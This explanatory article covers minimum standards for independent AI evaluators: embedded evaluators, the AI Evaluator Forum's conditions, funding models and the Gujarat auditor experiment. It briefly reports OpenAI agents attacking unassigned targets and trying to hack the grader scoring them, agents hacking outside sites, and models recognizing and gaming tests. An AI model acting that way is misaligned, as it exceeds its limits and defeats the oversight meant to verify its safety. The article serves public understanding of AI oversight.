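# Minimum standards for independent AI evaluators: independence, protection from retaliation and diversity of viewpoint

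## What are independent AI evaluators, and why are minimum standards being written for them?

An independent AI evaluator is an outside organization that tests an AI company's models or examines how the company handles safety, and reaches its own conclusions. Evaluators mostly examine frontier AI companies, which build the most capable general-purpose models. These are OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (the maker of Claude) and a few rivals such as Google and Meta. Until late summer 2026, evaluation was a small field that few people outside the industry had heard of. Within about a week that September, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let evaluators work inside their companies, and a network of evaluators published a letter listing the minimum conditions that would make such work credible.

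### What evaluators do

Most evaluations start with researchers giving an AI system a series of questions or scenarios and analyzing its responses. WFAE's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), a report from NPR, distinguishes between tests of what a system can do, searches for problematic behavior, and assessments of a company's safety protocols.

Evaluators run capability tests to find out whether a model could, for example, help someone hack a company or build a biological weapon. If it could, the developer can make the public version refuse such requests. SecureBio, a nonprofit that specializes in biological risk, runs these tests before a model's release and checks whether the safeguards work. Evaluators also run behavior tests to find out whether a model lies or does things nobody assigned it to do. A developer that learns of such behavior may disclose it or postpone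 the release.

Evaluators now examine much more than the models themselves. In March 2026, METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), probably the best-known evaluator, published the results of red-teaming Anthropic's internal monitoring system, which means that its staff attacked the system to find weaknesses. The system monitors Anthropic's AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own. In May, METR reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that deals with automated AI research, which is closer to checking a company's work than to testing a model. In August, it published an investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models.

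None of this certifies that a model is safe. Alex Mallen, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, told NPR that it is very hard to learn much from test results about behavior outside the specific settings of the test. Models have also become better at recognizing tests, and may behave well because they are being tested. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them" in situations where the models believe nobody is watching. Mallen does think there is now fairly strong evidence that current systems, when they game a task, are not pursuing some long-term goal beyond it. Still, if tests of a finished model are unreliable, it makes sense to look at how the company trained it and how it behaves in daily use, which is hard to do from outside the company.

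### Who runs the tests

Companies test their own models first. The *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), from the companies' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, describes the usual sequence, in which internal teams assess what a model can do and whether the safeguards are adequate, and a third party may support either step "where appropriate". Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the evaluation company Humane Intelligence, objected at a 2024 workshop that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves", according to Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024).

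The common remedy is for the company to let an outside evaluator test a model, often before release, on terms they agree beforehand. The company does not always pay for this. METR takes no compensation for its evaluations, though Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens (the units in which companies meter the use of a model). But the company controls the schedule. SecureBio disclosed that OpenAI had agreed to give it five business days to test OpenAI's Astra model before release, but that it got four. AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard for such work, says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20.

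Embedded evaluation goes further by placing an evaluator's staff inside the company, with access to its internal systems and people. Since October 2026, six METR employees have had Anthropic hardware, office space and system access roughly equivalent to that of the company's risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. People in that position can compare what a company claims to do with what it does. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Joe Bak-Coleman (2026), in the critical essay *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, traces the model to the resident inspectors of the nuclear industry. Both comparisons make the arrangement look slightly stronger than it is, because bank supervisors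 and nuclear inspectors work for the state and the company cannot ask them to leave, while embedded AI evaluators are so far there at the company's invitation.

Finally, researchers can test a model without asking the company, as METR occasionally does with models already on the market. These researchers get no inside information, and the company has no say in who they are, but it still controls their accounts. In 2024 an open letter, *A Safe Harbor for Independent AI Evaluation*, objected that the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others often prohibited this research. 01net's *Lettera aperta per la ricerca e valutazione indipendente dell'AI* reported that a company could enforce the terms by suspending a researcher's account, and that the fear of losing access could by itself discourage people.

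### The organizations

The evaluators are much smaller than the companies they evaluate. METR, a nonprofit, has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to a CNBC article from October that Formosa Deportiva (2026), an Argentine site, reposted. The leading AI companies employ thousands of people and have raised tens of billions of dollars. METR is growing fast, though. In August it announced about $71 million in commitments over six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024.

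Transluce, another nonprofit, investigates incidents, runs evaluations and builds software for analyzing what AI agents do, according to its *Governance* page. Redwood Research, Mallen's employer, focuses on the risk that humans lose control of AI systems. Apollo Research, another of the small groups the companies have turned to, is known mainly for testing whether models deceive their users and developers.

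Some evaluators are for-profit companies. Vals AI is a startup that builds benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) for particular industries. It grew from eight employees to roughly 30 during 2026 and announced a $40 million funding round in August. Faculty is the only evaluator named here with a very large corporate owner, Accenture, one of the world's largest consulting firms. In September, Anthropic chose Faculty as its first embedded evaluator.

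Governments have evaluators too. Britain has the AI Security Institute (AISI), and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). NIST (2026), the US federal standards agency, describes CAISI as working on measurement "in close concert with industry". Both countries belong to an international network for the science of AI evaluation that dates from 2024. UK AISI (2026) lists ten members, including Japan, Kenya and the European Union.

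Kevin Werbach, who directs an AI accountability lab at the University of Pennsylvania's Wharton School, told CNBC that this whole ecosystem is "not robust enough right now". That seems right, given what the companies began to ask of it.

### The summer's incidents and the September pledges

The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* reported that Amodei called in June 2026 for mandatory tests by qualified third parties in four areas: cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, a government agency could block a model that posed unacceptable risk.

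That summer, AI agents from leading companies hacked into outside websites and interacted with US government sites in unexpected ways, according to an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026). Amodei was most alarmed by the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack into the "grader" that scored their performance. He wrote that similar, less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic, and that every frontier AI company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had been its own. A few days before he published, a researcher named Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic and accused the company and his previous employer, OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives".

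The first proposal in Amodei's essay, published on September 12, was that each frontier AI company give "ongoing, employee-like access to a team of embedded third-party evaluators", with METR as his example. The evaluators would verify that the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess alignment (roughly, whether a model's goals and conduct match what people intend) in both the training process and finished models. "Anthropic is unilaterally committing to this step now," he wrote. The social media post announcing the essay used slightly stronger wording, "permanent, employee-level access to our systems", as quoted in Formosa Deportiva's *We must slow the pace*, a repost of the Guardian's report. The headline of Nolan (2026) in Fortune, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, also used "permanent".

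Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that having "independent evaluators with employee-like access" was a great idea and added, "we will do the same". He promised more detail soon. Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", which endorsed the idea but did not commit him to it.

Amodei said that evaluators should have the right to publish their key findings "without editorial control" by the company. Days later, OpenAI agreed that assessors should have "editorial independence". Both phrases come from a Reuters report in The Indian Express, *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*. They are the most demanding parts of the pledges, because a company can give evaluators extensive access and still risk little if it controls what they publish.

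The pledges left most of the practical terms open, including who pays, how much "employee-like" covers, and to whom the evaluators report. Anthropic wrote that same month that there were "as yet, no standards" for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report their findings. OpenAI said in October that it was finalizing contracts with assessors, but it had not presented its own plan when Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* covered METR's arrival at Anthropic.

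### Why a minimum

Without agreed standards, AI companies tend to set the terms of an evaluation, as the stronger party. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate what evaluators accept. An evaluator that holds out for more time or freer publication risks being denied access and losing the work to a less demanding competitor. If evaluators kept to a shared minimum, a company could no longer get terms below it by going to another evaluator. A shared minimum would also help readers. Conrad Stosz, Transluce's head of governance, calls transparency in the field "quite poor overall right now", and an outsider who reads that a third party tested a model often can't tell whether the testing involved a month of serious work or four hurried days.

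*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) argues that AI should have trusted inspectors before its first disaster. Its example is the TÜV system of technical inspection, which began after a steam boiler exploded at a German brewery in 1865 and killed a person. More than 20 businessmen then founded an association to inspect and insure boilers, which grew into TÜV. The paper also warned, a year before the pledges, that small assessors could easily come to depend on the companies they assess. The European Union's AI Office has been working on the same problem as a regulator, and held a workshop on the qualifications and independence that outside evaluators should have (European Commission, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*).

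### The AI Evaluator Forum and its letter

The AI Evaluator Forum is a network of third-party evaluators that sets standards for their own work. Transluce founded the Forum and chairs it through Stosz, and Bak-Coleman counts twelve member organizations. In December 2025 the Forum published AEF-1, a standard and checklist of operating conditions for third-party evaluations. METR staff contributed to it, according to METR's *November 2025 progress report* (2025). AEF-1 came before the pledges, and the prospect of evaluators working inside the companies created a need for further standards.

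The Forum's answer came on September 18, six days after Amodei's essay. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) is a public letter addressed in effect to every frontier AI company. It opens by welcoming the executives' calls for embedded evaluators, with links to posts by Amodei, Musk, Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. Then it sets five conditions:

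1. **Independence.** Companies should rely on evaluators that they do not own or govern, that have no other significant business with them, that accept no reward contingent on their findings, that disclose and mitigate conflicts of interest, and that keep full editorial control.
2. **Differing viewpoints.** Companies should embed several organizations with expertise in different areas of risk, and should encourage them to report where they disagree with one another or with company staff.
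3. **Transparency.** Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings, access and terms, and should be able to speak directly to the company's board and to publish, subject only to a time-limited redaction process for a short list of protected interests such as security and privacy.
4. **Protection from retaliation.** Evaluators who choose reasonable methods and reach unflattering conclusions should have protection against retaliatory lawsuits and confidence that their funding will continue.
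5. **Access.** Companies should give evaluators the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, with exceptions for the sensitive data of customers and other third parties.

The signatories call the list incomplete and want such conditions "standardized, codified, and enforced". The letter has no means of enforcement. The White House accord of September 29, in which the leading companies said they would work with an outside auditor or evaluator, is voluntary and has none either. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed making embedded evaluators part of federal legislation.

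More than 100 people had signed the letter at launch, and by mid-October Transluce reported more than 200. All signed in a personal capacity. They include the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency. The signers also include people who rarely agree about AI. Kokotajlo is known for forecasts of imminent superintelligence, Arvind Narayanan of Princeton for arguing that AI is a normal technology, and Joy Buolamwini for her work on bias in face recognition. This breadth suggests that people can want these conditions without sharing any particular view of the danger.

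Many signatories run or work for organizations that could do the evaluating, including the heads of Transluce and Vals AI and a member of METR's policy staff. Evaluators have good reasons to favor more evaluation. Bak-Coleman goes further and doubts that the Forum's members meet their own first condition, because of their funders and their staff's past jobs.

The signatories write that embedded evaluations "cannot address all oversight needs" and should complement other outside scrutiny, including greater public transparency and broader access for independent researchers. The METR staff at Anthropic can see far more than a professor with an ordinary account, but there are only six of them, and Anthropic granted their access.

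## Does it matter who chooses and pays the evaluator?

An evaluator that depends on a company for its next contract has a reason to go easy on that company. This is true even if nobody offers a bribe or mentions the contract, because the evaluator knows that a harsh report might lose it the work. In the CNBC article that Formosa Deportiva reposted, Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, described the worry of an auditor who gives an unfavorable report: "Is my business going to dry up?"

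Letting companies choose and pay their evaluators can do damage even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose two evaluators use different methods in good faith, and one tends to find fewer problems. That evaluator will probably get more work from the companies, hire more staff and come to look like the leader of the field.

Concern for reputation can counter this pressure. A company hires an outside evaluator largely to convince other people, and an evaluator known to be lenient is unlikely to convince them. So evaluators have a reason to protect their reputations, and companies have some reason to want strict evaluators. But this only works if readers can tell careful evaluations from careless ones, and readers of AI evaluations often can't.

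NTIA's *Independent Evaluations* (2024), part of a US government report on AI accountability, points out that companies may judge themselves too leniently. An outside evaluator that needs the company's business may also be somewhat lenient, and labeling its report "independent" makes this harder to spot.

A company can choose its evaluator without paying it, or pay an evaluator that someone else chose. METR charges Anthropic nothing, but Anthropic still decided to give it access. CNA reported in October that experts were concerned that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers.

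### The Gujarat experiment

Some unusually good evidence comes from industrial pollution in India. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) reports a two-year field experiment that Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran with Gujarat's state pollution regulator.

Since 1996, Gujarat had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit by an outside firm, which the plant chose and paid. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and the boiler stack, and sent their report to the plant and the regulator. The safeguards were quite strict on paper. Each audit team needed members with relevant degrees, the regulator had to recertify the team every two years, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. An auditor that filed inaccurate reports could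 lose its certification.

Regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the audit system produced unreliable information. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but the researchers estimated that doing the job properly at a typical textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors evidently weren't taking all the measurements.

The researchers took all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions and randomly placed about half of them under new rules for 2009 and 2010:

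1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. The auditor received a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool of money that the researchers had raised. This covered the cost of the average audit and left a small profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges came back unannounced and repeated a random 20% of the readings, typically about ten days later. The researchers called these visits backchecks.
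4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

To score accuracy, the researchers subtracted the backcheck reading for each pollutant from the auditor's reading and divided the result by the standard deviation of the backcheck readings (a measure of how widely they vary). They averaged these differences separately for water and air pollutants, then averaged the two figures. An auditor whose readings matched the backchecks scored zero, and one who underreported scored below zero.

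Near the end of the second year, the colleges also backchecked a sample of plants under the old rules, without warning the auditors that this might happen. The researchers could then compare auditors' reports with independent readings under both systems.

The old system was as bad as people had said. Auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for suspended particulate matter, an air pollutant, and that 73% fell in the narrow band between 75% and 100% of the limit. In the backchecks, only 19% of plants fell in that band, and 59% exceeded the limit. Across all pollutants, about 85% of the auditors' readings met the standard, compared with about 56% of backcheck readings, so roughly 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance.

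Duflo and colleagues concluded that auditors were fabricating data. Plants knew the audit dates in advance, so part of this gap could be because they ran cleaner on those days. But emissions fluctuate, which makes it hard to land just below a limit repeatedly.

Under the new rules, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, from 29 percentage points to between 5 and 6, and average underreporting fell by nearly 70%. Some misreporting continued, since auditors still put 39% of the particulate readings in the suspicious band just below the limit, compared with 14% in the backchecks.

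Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at once (nine in the first year and 15 in the second), so the researchers could check whether the new system had simply attracted better auditors. The same firms reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at the plants under the new rules. A direct comparison of these firms' readings with the backchecks found a difference in the same direction, but it used much less data and the result was less certain (a p-value of 0.12). It is encouraging that the same firms in Gujarat reported quite differently under different incentives, because Max Bazerman and colleagues had argued that auditors who are deeply involved in their clients' interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial.

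A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that the plants under the new rules also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. The researchers calculate that a shift of 0.13 standard deviations in one common measure of water pollution is about 27 milligrams per liter, where the legal limit is 30. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by the economists' research network, J-PAL, gives the reduction as 28%.

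Most of that average fall came from water pollution and the dirtiest plants. The change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely moved. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules also pushed up the estimate. When the researchers capped the highest 1% of readings, the effect shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, though they give reasons to think the extreme readings were genuine.

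The dirtiest plants reacted most because an honest report was much more dangerous for them than for plants slightly over the limit. When the regulator's own inspectors found a plant at more than ten times the limit, the regulator threatened closure or cut off its utilities in more than 70% of cases. It did so in fewer than 10% of cases when a plant was less than 50% over the limit.

The researchers also estimated that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits of about $7,300, but they called these numbers "far from definitive".

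### Which part of the reform did the work?

The researchers introduced the changes as a package because they had too few plants to test each one separately. The Gujarat experiment therefore shows that the combination works, but not that random assignment or a central pool of money works on its own.

There is limited evidence about which of the new rules mattered. When accuracy pay began in the second year, reported pollution at the plants under the new rules rose by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. That suggests the bonus mattered, but this is a before-and-after comparison, and something else could have changed at the same time. Auditors also became more accurate at plants under the old rules if their work there had recently been backchecked. The researchers treat this as tentative evidence that the risk of a check matters by itself.

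They also explain why each part might fail alone. If auditors are paid more but nobody checks their work, they can take the extra money and audit as before. If someone checks their work but the plant still hires them, they still benefit from a reputation for leniency. If an authority assigns them but the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring, they will still skip measurements. Duflo and colleagues cite a study of hospital purchasing in Buenos Aires by Di Tella and Schargrodsky (2003) that fits this reasoning. Higher wages reduced corruption there only when the chance of an audit was reasonably high.

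Proposals for AI evaluators mostly focus on who funds them. The Gujarat results only partly support that focus, because the researchers also changed who picked the auditor and whether anyone checked the auditor's work.

### Credit ratings and company accounts

The evidence from finance is less clean, but it points in the same direction. The company that issues a bond often pays the agency that rates it, and Duflo and colleagues describe two studies of the effects. Griffin and Tang (2011) studied one agency's ratings of collateralized debt obligations, which are bundles of loans. The agency's internal surveillance team had judged these products more accurately than the more business-minded team that rated them, and the gap in accuracy predicted later downgrades.

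Strobl and Xia (2011) compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by issuers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the issuer-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. The comparison was not randomized, and two agencies can disagree for good reasons, but it is harder to think of a good reason for the disagreement to grow with the business at stake.

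Koivula and Tlaie use the best-known case, the energy company Enron. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned millions in consulting fees from Enron and ignored signs of fraud. But this is one extreme example, and the effect of the audit fee can't be separated from that of the consulting fees, so the case doesn't show how often an audit fee alone corrupts an audit.

After such scandals, governments have mostly regulated auditors but still let companies choose them. After Enron, the US Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created a body to oversee the auditors of public companies and restricted the other services they could sell to their audit clients. Three former chairmen of the Securities and Exchange Commission supported requiring companies to change auditors periodically, but Congress didn't adopt the rule. In 2008, New York's attorney general reached an agreement for credit rating agencies to be paid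 upfront. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues wrote that they knew of no enacted reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed third-party auditors' incentives.

In the same tradition, the Minimum Conditions letter's independence condition still allows the company to pay for the evaluation, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the findings. A flat fee removes the most obvious incentive to report favorable findings, but the evaluator may still worry about being hired again. This is presumably why the letter separately calls for evaluators to have confidence in their continued funding.

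### What carries over to AI

Duflo and colleagues believe that the basic conflict of interest exists in every third-party audit market, though they warn that their measurements may not apply to other sectors. Their work seems to give good reason to expect that company-hired AI evaluators will be too lenient, but no basis for estimating by how much. The Gujarat auditors were apparently inventing readings, whereas an AI evaluator under pressure would more likely choose narrower tests or describe an ambiguous result slightly more favorably.

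That kind of leniency is hard to catch with a backcheck. A pollution reading is a number with a legal limit, and a second team can repeat the measurement ten days later. A second team could also rerun specific AI tests on the same version of a model, which would expose fabrication and some kinds of carelessness but wouldn't show whether the first team had chosen the right tests. When an embedded evaluator judges that a company takes its safety commitments seriously, a second team has no equally simple way to check that judgment.

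Random assignment would be awkward too. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, with more capacity than the experiment needed. AI evaluators are few and specialized, and it would make little sense for a random draw to send SecureBio's biologists to look for deceptive behavior. Evaluators also need time to learn a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in fields where getting to know a client takes a lot of work. An authority could also draw lots only among evaluators with the same specialty.

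The plants in Gujarat cleaned up because a regulator could cut off their electricity. Anthropic's and OpenAI's September pledges gave no one a comparable power. More honest AI evaluations might still influence customers, investors and a company's board, but the fall in pollution is probably the Gujarat result that applies least to AI.

One difference favors AI, which is that it has few leading evaluators. Duflo and colleagues think reputation works better in concentrated markets, and their companion study found that a reputation for accuracy brought somewhat higher fees even in Gujarat. Journalists also now read the AI evaluators' reports, so a scandal would hurt their business. But the economists add that even very concentrated audit markets in the United States hadn't kept reporting reliable without regulatory oversight.

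There aren't hundreds of frontier AI companies to randomize, but a comparable experiment on AI evaluators could randomize the evaluations instead. Several teams would examine the same model, some paid by the developer and others funded from elsewhere, and another team would repeat a sample of their tests without knowing who had paid. The main arguments about AI evaluators' funding rest on weaker evidence. Koivula and Tlaie reason from financial auditing, and Bak-Coleman from a map of donors and careers.

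### When the company pays

Anthropic wants the evaluation and pays Faculty, Accenture's AI business, to do it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, an AFP report from September 18, said that Anthropic would fund Accenture's work directly because of its "importance and urgency".

Anthropic and Accenture each committed at least $1 billion over five years, according to CNA's *Anthropic, Accenture to invest $2 billion in AI model evaluation*. Together that is at least $400 million a year, but they describe it as money to build capacity for this kind of work, and they plan to work with other evaluators and developers too. The commitment came within a week of an essay, and no other arrangement discussed here has produced money on this scale.

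It also gives Anthropic the most leverage. Anthropic could decline to renew the contract, narrow the next assignment or send the work to someone else. Accenture is so big that it could survive the loss, but the people who run its AI business would still notice. Accenture also has its own billion dollars to earn back, and it needs AI companies as customers to do that. (It has other business with Anthropic too, which raises a separate conflict.)

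Anthropic has said that there is "no settled system for funding independent evaluation" and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. By October it was also telling the public that evaluators should have no stake in Anthropic and should not depend on it financially or operationally, as Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* reported. An evaluator that Anthropic funds directly probably cannot fully meet that requirement. A long contract with a fixed fee would help, because Anthropic would have fewer chances to penalize an evaluator that displeased it.

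### When donors pay

METR relies mainly on donations instead. Its founder, Beth Barnes, wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum (as elizabethbarnes) that making independence a priority had shaped its funding. METR says its donors include the Audacious Project (a funding initiative housed at TED), the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences, the Packard Foundation and individuals from the trading firm Jane Street. It refuses donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies.

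This work is expensive for a charity to support. Barnes says METR has to hire people who might otherwise work at AI companies, so it must compete with them on pay. Donors can provide serious money, and have committed $71 million to METR. Still, it took METR six months to raise less than a fifth of what Anthropic and Accenture together plan to spend in an average year.

AI companies can still put pressure on an evaluator that takes none of their money. METR, for example, uses free tokens from the companies and needs their permission to see anything confidential, and a company could withdraw both. The donation model removes the fee, but the company still chooses its evaluator.

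Donors also have leverage, especially when there are few of them. Epoch AI's *Funders* shows that the nonprofit, which tracks AI progress and maintains the FrontierMath benchmark, has received at least $34 million since March 2025 from one philanthropic funder, Coefficient Giving, including $22.7 million in October 2026. This doesn't mean that Coefficient Giving tells Epoch what to conclude. But an organization in that position would have a difficult year if its main donor lost interest, and its staff know which subjects that donor cares about. METR has more donors, which gives it some protection.

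### Where the donors' money comes from

Bak-Coleman raises a more fundamental objection to philanthropic funding in a November 2026 essay. He argues that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities, that these charities finance organizations that present themselves as independent evaluators, and that staff move freely among the companies, charities and evaluators. He says many members of the AI Evaluator Forum grew with money from effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its donations and has long funded work on the dangers of AI. He allows for a few exceptions, such as the Center for Democracy and Technology.

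He imagines the same structure in the oil industry and asks whether anyone would call inspectors of BP and Shell independent if a charity with money from the companies' investors paid for them. He also mentions tobacco and pharmaceuticals, with a link to a review by Cochrane, a medical research network, on industry sponsorship and research outcomes.

Bak-Coleman takes his standard from METR's own conflict-of-interest policy. Under that policy, staff should imagine publishing the full details of a potential conflict and consider whether a reasonable outsider would have materially less trust in the assessment. He thinks a nonprofit between the investor and the evaluator isn't enough to pass this test. According to The Straits Times, David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, has also questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff.

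METR says in response that it takes no funding from AI companies or their executives. This doesn't fully answer the objection, because someone can own a large stake in an AI company without working there. METR publishes the names of many donors, which lets outsiders look for such stakes. The names help less when the money comes through a pooled fund, such as one of Longview Philanthropy's, because the fund's name doesn't identify its donors.

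Bak-Coleman also expects people to reply that some of the billionaires have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles, and that some former AI company employees have sold their shares or changed their minds. He answers that individual actions and intentions are irrelevant, because the structure remains and the public has to find the evaluators credible.

Bak-Coleman is right that perception matters, since an evaluation that nobody trusts is of little use. But the situation he describes differs from the one in Gujarat. A polluting plant there gained directly from a false report and could fire an auditor who refused to write one. An investor who donates to an evaluator would gain from a lenient report only through the value of the investment, and might have to act through a charity's staff to punish a strict one. Many donors in this field also give because they think AI is dangerous, so any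 pressure they apply could easily favor alarming findings. That would also be a bias, but not the one that the comparison with BP suggests. His essay documents many connections but no case in which a donor changed a finding.

If METR turned away every funder with an indirect interest in AI companies, it would have to rely more on governments or on the companies themselves. Relying on the companies would replace an indirect conflict of interest with a direct one, which would be worse.

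### A pooled industry fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose that AI companies keep paying evaluators but no longer choose them. Each leading company would contribute a share of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, with 0.05% as the suggested rate, to a common AI Assessment Fund. At the spending levels they used in 2025, between $19 billion and $100 billion per company, each would contribute about $10 million to $50 million, which they compare to the average audit fees of S&P 500 companies. Contributions would rise with the companies' spending, and philanthropists could add to the fund.

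The fund would select and pay the assessors. An independent nonprofit would run it, with advice from industry and civil society. This arrangement would also reduce the antitrust problems that can arise when competitors pool money. The Frontier Model Forum, the companies' industry body, could start the fund by expanding its AI Safety Fund, which an outside organization, the Meridian Institute, initially administered. The proposal also includes entry requirements for assessors, approved evaluation methods that could change with the technology, and a rule that assessors who work with a single AI company must rotate after a set period.

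This resembles Gujarat's central pool. It would make a harsh report less risky for an assessor, who could upset OpenAI and still get work from the fund. The sums also look plausible, since five companies at the top of the range would provide $250 million a year, several times what METR raised in its six months.

The companies could still apply pressure together. As long as contributions are voluntary, a company can reduce them or leave. The fund's managers would know this and might avoid assessors whom several contributors disliked, even without being told to. This is more likely if the Frontier Model Forum starts the fund, so another founder would be better. The fund also couldn't make a company admit an assessor, and a company that may refuse the fund's choice keeps much of its power over who evaluates it.

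A single fund would itself have considerable power, because an assessor it rejected might have nowhere else to go. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, welcomed embedded evaluators but similarly cautioned against letting a handful of entities control oversight. Koivula and Tlaie would let a second reviewer check assessments, which is somewhat like the backcheck. They don't propose random assignment, but the Gujarat experience is a reason to add it where several assessors are qualified.

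### Levies, public money and license fees

A levy would make contributions compulsory, so a company that disliked a report could not respond by withholding money. Gujarat has moved in this direction. In 2015, its regulator adopted random assignment of auditors across the state, and the plants concerned must pay a fixed cost for their audits. According to J-PAL, software makes the assignments so that neither the auditors nor the regulator's officials can influence who audits whom.

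Under an AI levy with the same design, companies could exert pressure mainly through politics. They could lobby over the rate, the definition of a frontier AI company, and who sits on the body that spends the money. Such lobbying is slower and more visible than dropping a contractor, and it is hard to aim at a particular evaluator. However, a levy needs a law, whereas the companies could start a voluntary fund immediately.

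Evaluators already receive small amounts of government money. METR gets some support from Britain's AI Security Institute and earns a small part of its income from a contract to advise the European AI Office. A government can pay for work that no company or donor wants to support, and taxpayers have no stake in a favorable report, but the government in office may have one. Trump has praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing", and CNBC described him as unwilling to impede an industry that is driving the economy and the stock market. An evaluator that depended on grants from such a government would have to consider how its reports might affect its next grant. METR's mix of private donors and two foreign public bodies looks sensible for this reason, since no single funder could close it down by withdrawing its money.

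Under licensing, a government decides who is qualified and the companies pay the evaluators. Fathom, a policy nonprofit, proposed such a system in 2025, in which licensed groups called independent verification organizations would compete in a marketplace. Several bills now draw on the idea. Andrew Freedman, Fathom's chief executive, told CNBC that evaluators without government oversight could become beholden to the big AI companies for revenue and "start rubber-stamping stuff".

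But Gujarat's auditors were licensed too. They had to be qualified, the regulator recertified them every two years, and they could lose their licenses for a false report. The plants still chose and paid them, the regulator rarely looked closely at their reports, and almost 30% of their readings falsely showed compliance. If a licensing law lets AI companies shop among approved evaluators, the evaluators will have the same reason to please them, and the reliability of their reports will depend heavily on whether the licensing body checks their work. The licensing body could also assign evaluators and order repeat tests, with the companies still paying.

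## Which ties to an AI company should disqualify an evaluator?

An evaluator can depend on an AI company in ways unrelated to its fee. The company might own part of the evaluator or do other business with its parent. The person running the tests might have recently worked at the company, still hold its shares, or hope to work there soon. Some of these ties are serious enough to disqualify the evaluator. For others, telling readers about them is probably enough. Most of the disagreement is about which ties belong in which group.

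### What the letter rules out

The independence condition in the AI Evaluator Forum's letter sets outright limits on ownership or governance, other significant commercial business, and rewards that depend on findings. Evaluators only have to disclose and mitigate any other potential conflict of interest.

The ban on contingent rewards is the easiest rule to apply, because a lawyer can check compliance by reading the contract. It is also the least likely to exclude evaluators with conflicts of interest, since the hope of another contract can influence them the same way a bonus would.

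A subsidiary of an AI company fails the ownership limit. But the letter gives no percentage, so it is unclear whether a company with a 2% stake "owns" an evaluator.

"Other significant commercial business" is even vaguer. "Other" presumably exempts payment for the evaluation itself. "Significant" could mean large in dollars or large as a share of the evaluator's income, and the two readings give opposite answers for a startup and a giant consulting firm. Some benefits also fall outside all three limits. For example, METR discloses that it gets free tokens from AI companies and also uses them for its general research. These tokens are worth money, but they aren't commerce and don't depend on any finding.

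All three limits apply to organizations. The letter has no specific rule about the people who do the work, so their shares, former jobs and future plans fall under the general duty to disclose and mitigate. For more detail, the signatories point to AEF-1.

### What AEF-1 forbids and what it only requires evaluators to disclose

AEF-1, *Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*, includes a checklist that evaluators fill in for a particular evaluation. The Forum's letter lists Transluce, METR and SecureBio as early adopters. SecureBio adds its own practices, such as keeping some test tasks private.

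The closest reading of AEF-1's independence rules comes from a hostile critic, Bak-Coleman. After his November essay on the evaluators' funders, people involved in the Forum pointed him to AEF-1. He read it and wrote a second essay, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026). The provisions that this essay quotes and describes fall into two groups.

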